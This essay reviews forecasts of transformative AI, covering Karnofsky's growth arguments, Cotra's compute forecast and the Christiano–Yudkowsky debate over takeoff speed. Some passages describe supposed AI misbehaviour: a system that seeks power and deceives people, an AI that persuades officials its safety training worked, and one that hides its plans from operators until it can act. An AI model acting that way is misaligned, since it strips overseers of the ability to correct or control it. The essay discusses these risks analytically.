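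The same essay explains how one century could determine the very long-run future. Digital people need not age, and whoever controlled their virtual world could program it to reset itself whenever certain things changed, such as who held power. Karnofsky thought this could preserve a dictatorship or a set of human rights for a very long time. Roodman's and Davidson's models provide no evidence on whether it would work.

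### Eight thousand years of 2% growth

Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, next asked how long growth could continue at its present pace. He took 2% a year, roughly the frontier rate. Output then doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it has multiplied by

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

To estimate the number of atoms in the Milky Way, he took the highest mass estimate he found, 4.5 trillion times the mass of the sun, and treated it all as hydrogen, the lightest atom. That gives about 5.4 × 10^69 atoms, which is probably too many. Even with that many atoms, the economy would have to produce about six times today's world output per atom. Nobody could bring in more atoms from outside the galaxy within the 8,200 years, because it is about 129,000 light-years across and nothing travels faster than light.

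The result hardly depends on the atom count. At 2% growth, output rises tenfold every 116 years, so an economy with a ceiling a million times higher would reach it only about 700 years later. Karnofsky cited a similar calculation for energy, in which use growing by 2.3% a year would take up the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years. Faster growth would reach the limit sooner, in at most about 250 years if the economy doubled every year and about 20 if it doubled every month.

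Growth of a few per cent a year is therefore a short episode, only a couple of centuries old. Karnofsky named three ways it could end:

- In stagnation, growth slows until the economy approaches its maximum size.
- In explosion, growth accelerates until it hits the limits.
- In collapse, a catastrophe such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic ruins civilisation or wipes out humanity.

Karnofsky did not think stagnation was the most likely outcome, because his chart of the economy since 5000 BCE shows growth accelerating dramatically. But the slowdown since the 1960s is too short to see on a chart that covers so much time.

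The calculation shows that growth must end at some point, but it gives no reason to expect the end soon. A century of 2% growth multiplies output about sevenfold, which leaves a factor of more than 10^69 before the limit. If every century before the deadline were equally likely to be the last, the chance for this one would be about 1 in 82. Karnofsky relied on Roodman's extrapolation and the possibility of AI to place the change in this century.

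### Can one atom hold a world economy?

Some readers thought the atom argument was too obvious to need stating. Others replied that growth does not have to use up material, since people can keep making more valuable things from the same atoms. Karnofsky (2021), in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, answered them on August 27 with the most generous assumptions he could make. He supposed that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as the world now produces in a year, that a person could live a whole year of such seconds, and that every atom in the galaxy could be such a person. At 2% growth, the economy would still reach that total value in about 9,150 years. (He counted 300 million seconds in a year when there are about 32 million, but correcting that moves the date by only about a century.) For growth to continue at 2% for another 1,200 years, each of those perfect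 years would have to become 20 billion times better.

Karnofsky added that the argument was "never meant to be a mathematical proof". He asked what positive reason there was to expect a trend a couple of centuries old to last another 10,000 years.

A critic addressed the question in two posts. *This can go on pt 2* argues that an economy many times larger need not contain experiences many times better. Americans today are about 50 times as rich as people in the Roman Empire were, yet hardly anyone would accept a 50 in 51 chance of death to avoid living in the Roman Empire. The critic also distrusted intuitions about atoms, and pointed out that a single hydrogen atom can in theory store 4 million bits.

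The objection about happiness is sound if growth means what statisticians measure, but Karnofsky had defined 2% growth as 2% more each year of whatever makes output valuable. The critic's Roman example does not apply under that definition, because the measured fiftyfold rise would overstate the rise in value. The remark about information is harder to answer because nobody knows how much value a given amount of matter can hold.

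In *This can go on pt 1*, the critic accepted that 2% growth could not last 8,200 years but proposed a fourth future, the "simmer scenario". In it, growth slows to between 0.2% and 0.5% a year and stays there for 25,000 years, the time the critic allows for reaching the nearest galaxy. If each atom could support an economy the size of today's world economy, growth could average more than 0.5% over that period. If each such economy needed as much matter as a human body, the critic put the possible average at 0.26%. With Karnofsky's count of about 10^70 atoms, the same calculations give roughly 0.6% and 0.4%, which leaves slightly more room for growth than the critic claimed.

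In such a world the economy would double about every 350 years, and the critic loosely guessed that something as important as the computer might come along every 500. No single century would settle the future. The scenario shows that slow growth can last far longer than the word "stagnation" suggests, and Karnofsky had already mentioned, in his August reply, growth that falls gradually and never recovers. But the critic did not claim that simmering was more likely than an explosion. The critic also granted that AI strong enough to take control from humans could raise growth a great deal, so whether this century is special still depends on whether such AI arrives.

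### PASTA

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky (2021) replaced the copying machine with a kind of AI he called PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). PASTA would do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, as one system or several working together. It could lack other human abilities, so he did not need to argue about artificial general intelligence.

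Karnofsky also sketched how a company might train it. In the simplest version, an AI plays a game in which its moves are to read papers, design experiments and plan manufacturing, and human judges score how far each move advances science. He called this wildly impractical and expected developers to train separate AIs for separate jobs, such as writing papers, finding errors in them and managing other AIs. Each kind would earn money in its own way, and eventually some combination of them would do all the research work that had needed people.

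PASTA would complete the feedback loop because it could find cheaper ways to make more PASTA. More output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and raise output again. Karnofsky wrote that the AI of 2021 could not do this because innovation was still limited by the number of people, which grows slowly.

Most of the growth models predict explosive growth when machines take over both research and the production of goods, but PASTA takes over only research. Karnofsky acknowledged this difference in a footnote to *A note on historical economic growth* and said he thought automated research would be enough. He may be right, but relying on research alone makes Benjamin Jones's objections about slow experiments and slow construction more pressing, since people would still do much of the building in the early stages. The definition of PASTA also doesn't specify how large the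 speed-up must be. A system that automated every research task but was still held back by laboratories would count as PASTA without causing explosive growth.

Karnofsky had a second reason to care about PASTA, one the growth models do not cover. Its designers might not know what it was trying to do. If training rewarded a system for advances that happened to bring it more electricity, the system might start to seek electricity for its own sake, and nobody might notice until it was powerful. He thought systems with such aims might deceive or defeat people, and an explosion in technology would leave little time to respond.

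### Where the dates came from

In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He listed these alongside three other sets of figures, though the definitions differ somewhat. The survey covered human-level machine intelligence, and Davidson's study covered artificial general intelligence.

| Source | By 2036 | Around mid-century | By 2100 |
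| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karnofsky | more than 10% | about 50% by 2060 | about 67% |
| Cotra's computing forecast | more than 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% by 2060 | about 70% |
| Davidson's earlier study | 8% | 13% by 2060 | 20% |

Neither Roodman's model nor Davidson's growth report has a row in the table, because neither gives a date for AI. In the e-book of the essays, Karnofsky called Cotra's forecast the main factor in his own, and his numbers follow hers closely except for 2100.

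Cotra's forecast, as Karnofsky summarised it, starts from the cost of training an AI about ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, where a single attempt takes days, weeks or months of thought. At 2021 prices this would cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the world's wealth. She then projected how fast computing would get cheaper and how much AI companies could spend, which she thought might reach $1 trillion or more. The forecast date is when companies could afford the training. Economic growth enters the forecast only as one reason budgets rise. Even a $1 trillion budget is a million times too small at 2021 prices, so better hardware and software have to make up the difference.

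The forecast assumes that computing power is the main obstacle, so its date would be too early if no one could find a way to give an AI millions of attempts at something like running a research project. It would be too late if researchers found a much more efficient way to train. The technical reviewers argued most about how hard the key tasks are to learn, and some thought Cotra had overestimated the difficulty. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific criticisms but still found the method useful for setting rough limits on the date.

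In an earlier study, Davidson tried to forecast AI using as little information about AI as possible. He started from Laplace's rule, the classic answer to how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. The rule implies that after N failures, the chance of a first success on the next try is 1/(N+2). If AI research began in 1956 and each year counts as one try, there had been 65 failures by the end of 2020, so the rule gives a 1 in 67 chance of success in 2021, about 20% by 2036 and about 55% by 2100.

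That estimate is too high, because the same rule would have given AI an even chance of arriving in the first year of research. Davidson adapted the method and got the lower figures in the table, 1% to 18% for 2036 and 5% to 35% for 2100. He also tried counting researchers' time and computing power instead of years. Both have grown so fast that the coming decades will contain a large share of all the effort ever made, even counting from the beginning of civilisation.

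Karnofsky described the study's probabilities as lower than his own, "but not much lower". That is fair for 2036, but his probabilities for 2060 and 2100 are more than three times as high, so most of the difference there has to come from Cotra's method and the survey. The survey is weak evidence, because researchers who were asked a differently worded question gave much later dates.

He used the growth models more modestly, as a perspective on how much proof to demand for transformative AI. His essay on the burden of proof took up the complaint that the world does not change as fast as PASTA would require. He said that steady growth is a reasonable starting point, and that it made him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036. But Roodman's curve implied explosive growth some time between 2043 and 2065, so such a change looks less strange in a longer view of history. He said outright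 that the curve was not his main forecast, so rejecting it would leave his probabilities almost unchanged.

In the same essay, Karnofsky addressed a harder objection, that this century is unlikely to be the most important. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on how "human" is defined. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky answered that civilisation and computers are both recent, and that a 10% chance of starting to settle the galaxy within 10,000 years is reasonable, which gives about 1 in 1,000 for each century. He put the chance for this century at 15–30%, and accepted that the evidence about AI had to justify raising the probability roughly a hundredfold.

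Karnofsky's 15–30% roughly matches the product of three estimates. He put the chance of transformative AI this century at about two-thirds. He gave at least a 50% chance that it would soon lead to a world in which humans were no longer the main force, and at least a 50% chance that whatever was then in charge could build a lasting civilisation. Multiplying the two-thirds by the first 50% gives 33%, and multiplying that by the second gives 17%. Neither 50% comes from a growth model or from Cotra.

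### If growth came in steps

Karnofsky cited Roodman's curve several times in the series while Garfinkel and others were disputing whether growth had accelerated steadily. On July 15, 2021, before most of the essays had appeared, he published the note on historical growth to explain how his argument would be affected if they were right.

If better data ruled out steady acceleration, Roodman's projection would have to be replaced, but Karnofsky expected the replacement to look similar. The main alternative is a series of growth modes, and Hanson had projected that another might begin within a century and double output every two weeks or less. Even a mode that doubled output only every two years would be over in forty years if it lasted for twenty doublings. Karnofsky conceded that growth modes need not follow a regular pattern, and called Hanson's projection just a best guess.

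This is the weakest part of the note, because Hanson's forecast of growth around 2020 proved too high and his dates for the next growth mode span two centuries. A funder who stopped relying on Roodman's curve would not get a comparable forecast from Hanson.

The argument that AI could restore the loop between people, ideas and output is less affected, because it does not depend on the ancient record. Karnofsky said that without the historical fit, this argument would still hold but be "some amount weaker", since there would no longer be historical evidence of the loop. His argument about the burden of proof requires only the undisputed fact that growth is much faster now than it was a few centuries ago.

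### An argument published to be attacked

Karnofsky gave the most space to the objection that no body of experts supported these claims. He agreed that no field of experts is devoted to forecasting transformative AI, which draws on economics, neuroscience, computing and history. He also agreed that the people discussing it were few, alike and insular, and said this had at times made him uneasy too. But he disagreed that people should wait for hundreds of specialists to reach a consensus. That could take decades, and he thought AI might resemble the COVID-19 pandemic, for which every extra year of preparation would have been valuable.

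Karnofsky wrote in *AI Timelines* that several years earlier, he and some colleagues had suspected this might be the most important century. They wanted to look for fatal flaws in the idea before acting on it too much, but could not state the case precisely enough for an economist or an AI researcher to refute it. So they wrote the technical reports and paid for outside reviews. He said he had since come to believe the hypothesis more strongly.

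The growth models received real but limited scrutiny. Economists reviewed Davidson's report, and Open Philanthropy published their comments, some of them sharp. Roodman's paper, which supplied the curve, had no such review, although Davidson's report covers much of its analysis. Karnofsky, who drew the essays' conclusions, had also prompted Davidson's investigation, and Davidson thanks him for this. Karnofsky noted in the essays that he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which was behind most of the reports.

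Similarly, he wanted the essays themselves either to draw more attention to the subject or to attract criticism that could change his mind. He invoked Cunningham's Law, the joke that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one, and reasoned that a better-known hypothesis would attract better critics. He did not discuss the risk that a popular series would also persuade people who cannot check it, so that a mistake could spread before anyone competent found it.

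Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy had produced the reports to inform its long-termist grants, and Astral Codex Ten judged that Cotra's draft alone was likely to affect millions of dollars of spending. For readers without grants to give, Karnofsky wrote a "Call to Vigilance". He asked them not to rush into action, because many things people might do about AI could just as easily make matters worse, and to put themselves in a position to act well later.

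## Does world output show an AI takeoff in time?

Karnofsky asked his readers to put themselves in a position to act on AI later. They might be able to judge when to act from world output, which statisticians already measure, but only if growth rises while people can still change the outcome. Kokotajlo doubted that it would. Yudkowsky expected almost no warning, and Christiano expected several years of very fast growth first. Growth up to late 2026 does not settle the question, although Christiano has since lost a related prediction about mathematics.

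### The point of no return

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that people trying to reduce AI risk should care about the "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to do so. It might come on the day a dangerous system finishes training, or through a gradual loss of influence over several years.

Kokotajlo argued that some AI abilities will eventually raise growth, once firms have built the products and factories that use them, and that some abilities, perhaps different ones, will bring the point of no return after a separate delay. He saw no reason for faster growth and the point of no return to arrive together, and put the burden of proof on anyone who thought they would. He also compared predicting AI from growth to predicting fossil fuel use from the temperature, because faster growth would be an effect of AI, not its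 cause.

Kokotajlo listed ways the point of no return could come first. Among them:

- An AI that costs a million dollars a day could still be worth its price to a political faction. Automating ordinary jobs requires AI that is cheaper than people.
- An AI with the wrong aims might only need to convince officials that its safety training had worked and that its critics were paranoid.
- Rival superpowers might keep their best AI for themselves instead of selling it.
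- AI that is good at persuasion might damage public debate so badly that safety problems became much harder to solve.
- Causing a global catastrophe might be easier than speeding up the world economy. He thought dozens of actors could already do the first and none the second.

Kokotajlo also offered a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but by his reading of Roodman's chart, growth only really picked up around 1850. In a discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a reader replied that growth was already speeding up by 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better gauge than world output, since growth should rise there first, but thought most of his points still held. The precedent is weaker than he made it sound, because growth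 in Roodman's series had passed 0.3% a year by 1400, ten times its rate in 5000 BCE, so the conquests came partway through the acceleration.

Kokotajlo also wanted to define "slow takeoff" by conditions before the point of no return, instead of by Christiano's four-year doubling. A takeoff would count as slower the more it had of five features: small failures to learn from, a variety of AI systems, widespread worry about AI, several projects close to the lead, and a world already changing in strange ways.

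Two invented cases show how a takeoff can be slow by one definition and fast by the other. In the first, new technology takes years to spread. Everyone is alarmed about AI and many firms compete, but world growth is still 3% when people lose control, and it later jumps to 300% without a period of 30% growth. That takeoff is slow by Kokotajlo's definition and fast by Christiano's. In the second, a government takes over the country's largest computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. A working year of 2,000 hours would cost $20 million, so the AI replaces few workers, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. Output later doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition but fast by Kokotajlo's.

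These cases show that the two dates can differ, but not how likely that is. Kokotajlo called his arguments inconclusive, though in a later comment he said that growth would probably come second. He also reported that Christiano was still not convinced. Christiano had told him that AI products will have far shorter development cycles than earlier products, so firms could deploy a product months or years before a substantially better version existed. That is plausible for software sold over existing networks, but less so for robots and factories, where Benjamin Jones's concern about slow construction applies.

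### Why Yudkowsky expected no warning

Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion when he answered Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* in an exchange that MIRI (2021), the research institute where he worked, published on 22 November 2021. He expected world output to stay on trend until the world abruptly ended, partly because governments and slow institutions would keep weaker AI out of most of the economy.

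His examples were vaccines and houses. Researchers can already design a vaccine in about a day but then spend years getting permission to sell it, so an AI that did the design in an hour would change almost nothing. Rich countries could raise output a great deal by allowing more building and more immigration, and they choose not to. If building houses is illegal, he wrote, "so will be AIs building houses". He thought inventions succeed in the modern economy only if they cleverly get around the rules. Making a slightly better version of e-gold, an early digital currency, was useless because e-gold was already illegal, whereas Bitcoin escaped regulators long enough to become enormous. An AI that could get around governments in the same way would already be dangerous.

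He also thought that AI systems just short of a takeoff might have no visible effects. In a nuclear pile, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If 1,000 neutrons produce 999, the reaction dies out, but in an almost identical pile where they produce 1,001, it grows without limit. He expected self-improving AI to have a similar threshold. An AI able to hide 95% of its plans from its operators would also have a reason to wait, so watching it would give little idea of what an AI would do once it could hide all of them and had a reason to act.

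Finally, he expected laboratories' prototypes to be well ahead of anything on sale. In his example, the company that ended the world could have used the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but the world would have ended a few years before regulators approved it.

Yudkowsky did allow that heavy spending on AI could add hundreds of billions of dollars a year to world output, and that a lightly regulated product such as a companion chatbot might earn as much. But several hundred billion dollars is less than 1% of world output, so it would be easy to miss among the usual fluctuations.

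### Christiano's reply

Christiano's main answer was that AI would overtake human researchers at improving AI when it was roughly as fast as they were. Because AI gets better at this work gradually, a much slower version would overtake them before any version could double its own abilities every ten seconds. He therefore expected the first doublings after that point to take something like a year rather than weeks.

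He applied the same reasoning to catastrophe. If one system could improve itself explosively in a day, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have done so first. This argument works if ability rises smoothly with effort, which Yudkowsky disputed with his comparison to a nuclear pile.

They also disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Yudkowsky treated it as a break in the trend. Christiano thought it resulted from a large laboratory entering a field previously occupied by individual programmers, a move that can produce such gains only once. He put annual research spending in 2021 at about $10 billion for AI and $100 billion for computer hardware, and expected trillions before a takeoff. He thought that with that much money invested in every promising idea, nobody could leap far ahead. Yudkowsky answered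 that breakthroughs often happen outside the areas that receive the most investment, as with the Wright brothers and the first nuclear reactor.

Regulation worried Christiano less. There was plenty to build besides houses and medicines, such as factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and power lines, and he found it improbable that every country would block them. He also thought technology companies could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year in AI revenue just by redirecting research they already paid for. And he thought that if a world-ending system could appear suddenly, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes do so too.

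He conceded that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. In a later comment he added that a fast takeoff would most likely happen while AI companies were only about 1% of the economy.

The rules that delay vaccines and houses mostly don't apply inside an AI laboratory, which can use its own systems in its research without waiting for approval. So Christiano may be right that AI research will speed up by recognisable steps, and Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo may also be right that little of the speedup will appear in world output at the time.

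### What each side would have bet on

Christiano repeatedly said he would bet Yudkowsky on almost anything, because he thought Yudkowsky was claiming credit for surprises he had not predicted. They struggled to find a bet because both expected existing trends to continue for a while, and if Yudkowsky was right about the end of the world, he could win only when it was too late to matter.

| Question | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
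| --- | --- | --- |
| World growth of 10% in some year before a catastrophe | very likely | hard to achieve, though possible |
| Four years in a row above 10% growth before 2045 | 25% | less likely, with no figure given |
| Income from Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming model | starts below $10 million a year, then doubles yearly | could stagnate for five years or leap within two |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8% | at least 16% |

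The growth bet came up in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a post in which Christiano recorded the Olympiad predictions. Yudkowsky had said that a doubling of the world economy in any four years looked more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano proposed the version in the table, which is weaker because four years of 10% growth raise output by only 46%. The growth would have to come from automation rather than, for example, recovery after a pandemic. So that Yudkowsky could also win, Christiano would concede if the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before, or if it became clear that there was no time left for four years of fast growth.

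His 25% is lower than one might expect from the best-known advocate of slow takeoff, mostly because of the 2045 deadline. He said he would give a higher probability without it. The bet is therefore a poor test of whether growth or catastrophe comes first, because a long delay in AI would also prevent four years of fast growth before the deadline.

An AI system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, and systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold in July 2025. A commenter reported that a prediction market on the Olympiad question had resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation. Christiano had said in advance that a win for Yudkowsky should count as one bit of evidence. This would double the weight of Yudkowsky's views relative to Christiano's, because Yudkowsky's forecast of 16% was twice Christiano's 8%. If no AI had won gold, the relative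 weight of Christiano's views would have risen by only about a tenth. Christiano later agreed with readers that neither man had thought hard about the question and that much smaller changes would be reasonable.

He also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Those are large changes for a mathematics contest, though they would be smaller if AI won in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems. He noted that a gold medal would have little bearing on his main argument. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so a jump there would not show that jumps happen in crowded, well-funded fields.

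### Measuring tasks instead of output

Open Philanthropy's later work on takeoff moved away from growth rates. Davidson's 2023 report, which he summarised in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, measures the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, to AI that could do all of them. According to Open Philanthropy, he chose this period because he thought the bigger disagreements were about the time before human-level AI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had measured the time after it.

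Davidson's model begins with Cotra's method of comparing the computing power needed to train an AI with the computing power available. He counts "effective" computing power, which rises when developers spend more, when chips improve and when better algorithms get more out of the same chips. He guessed that training AI for all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective computing power as training it for the first 20%, and interpolated between the two. If the requirement rises evenly on a logarithmic scale, each further 20% of tasks takes ten times as much, so training AI for 60% takes 100 times the starting amount.

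His most important change was to let AI help before it can do everything. In his model, AI that can do some tasks takes over part of the research on chips and software. That research produces more effective computing power, which makes it possible to train AI that can do more tasks. This makes the dates earlier than in a model where AI contributes nothing until it can do every task. It also explains how the median run can cover the whole gap in three years, which requires effective computing power to grow about 22-fold a year.

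The new measure in the *Takeoff speeds report* addresses part of Kokotajlo's objection, because it depends on what AI could do, not on what firms and regulators let it do. AI that can practise medicine counts even if a country bans AI doctors.

Davidson's scale only partly meets the objection. It weights tasks by economic value, so political persuasion and planning cyberattacks count for little, because few people do such work for pay. An AI could therefore pass the point of no return in Kokotajlo's sense while still scoring low on the scale. The scale also isn't based on an official statistic, so researchers have to judge which tasks AI could readily do. The GWP definitions at least avoided arguments of that kind.

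### How strong is the loop inside AI research?

Roodman's curve relied on a feedback loop across the whole economy, in which output supported more people and more people had more ideas. The loop in Davidson's 2023 model is much smaller and could run inside a few companies. Whether it speeds up or fades depends on how quickly improvements to AI get harder to find. Jones's equation from semi-endogenous growth theory describes this relationship.

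Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning how much work it can do on a given chip, and let C be the number of chips. If AI does all the research, the number of researchers L is A × C. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(λ+φ)

As before, λ measures how well researchers work in parallel and φ measures how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. With a fixed number of chips, this is the hyperbolic equation with B = λ + φ − 1. Progress accelerates if λ + φ is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less.

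Suppose AI software gets harder to improve at the rate that Bloom and his co-authors estimated for the US economy as a whole, which gives a φ of about −2 when λ is 1. B is then −2, and automating the research gives a burst of progress that fades. The burst would last only as long as companies kept adding chips. If the number of chips grew at the rate c, software quality would settle at a growth rate of

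λ·c / (1 − λ − φ)

or half of c with these numbers. A 40% annual increase in chips would support 20% annual growth in software quality. That is still a great deal faster than anything the number of human researchers could support, so AI research could matter enormously without exploding. But an estimate for the whole economy may be a poor guide to software, where φ could be much higher.

Christiano expected the loop to be stronger than this. In comments after the exchange, he estimated that human researchers double the efficiency of AI about once a year, that progress would be perhaps twice as fast when AI did most of the work, and that growth would be roughly hyperbolic from then on. The first doubling after that point would therefore take six months. How soon the formula reaches infinity depends on B, which he did not give. Counting from the start of that doubling, it takes no more than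 a year if B is 1, about 20 months if B is 0.5, and about seven and a half years if B is 0.1. So even someone confident that progress will accelerate should be unsure whether there will be months or years to respond.

World growth has typically varied by about 1.4 percentage points from year to year since 1950. For a rough estimate of the warning time, suppose that AI becomes noticeable in the statistics when it adds that much to growth. An AI sector that doubles every year adds 1.4 points once it is 1.4% of world output. It then takes about six more doublings, or six years, to become nearly as large as the rest of the economy. A sector that doubles every six months adds 1.4 points when it is only about 0.5% of output, and it catches up with the rest in a little under four years.

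If each doubling takes half as long as the last, starting from six months, the same climb takes less than a year. Annual figures would then give almost no warning, even though growth was smooth and began from a small base. Christiano's smooth takeoff is therefore compatible with Kokotajlo's objection to using world output as the gauge. Christiano's expectation of a four-year doubling also requires AI to spread through the economy while it is still improving at something like today's pace.

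### Output and AI in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, AI reached a level in mathematics that Christiano had thought only 8% likely by then, and Yudkowsky at least 16% likely. Yet world growth in 2025 and the IMF's forecast for 2026 were close to the average since 2019, so growth rates alone would not have revealed that anything unusual had happened.

Part of AI's effect was visible in investment, which was the main reason the IMF slightly raised its 2026 forecast. This spending reflects what investors expect from AI, and national accounts count it as output when firms build the data centres, whether or not the AI later makes anyone more productive. Both men had expected investment to rise before a takeoff, or at least allowed for it, so the rise is little help in deciding between their views.

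Flat growth does not distinguish Christiano's view from Yudkowsky's either, since Christiano expects the four-year doubling in the future and Yudkowsky predicted an unchanged trend. AI's effect on growth may also be delayed. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay pointed to work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that steam engines, electric motors and computers all required costly reorganisation before they raised output. Growth can even slow at first, so a few years of normal figures are weak evidence that AI will have small effects.

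AI advances without faster economic growth count against using world output to track how capable AI has become. Christiano's 2018 argument depends on weaker AI having a large effect on growth before much stronger AI exists. Each further advance that leaves growth near 3% makes that harder to believe. The argument would fail if AI came to do most AI research while world output was still growing at its usual rate.

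Some people have concluded that the definition should change. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a post written after the release of ChatGPT, considered the claim that governments will block AI in fields such as housing and medicine. If they do, it argued, people need another term for a world with very strong AI tools that do not make everybody rich. Changing the definition would keep the period of warning that many people meant by a slow takeoff, but give up the number that made Christiano's version testable.

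Tom Cunningham noted in *The Curve* (2025) that many people had published explicit forecasts of AI's abilities, but few had forecast its effects on GDP, employment, wages or asset prices. The most explicit economic forecast he knew of that allowed for strong AI was Epoch's GATE model. With so few economic forecasts, it is hard to tell whether 3% growth in 2026 is about what people who expected a takeoff should have predicted for this stage, or less.
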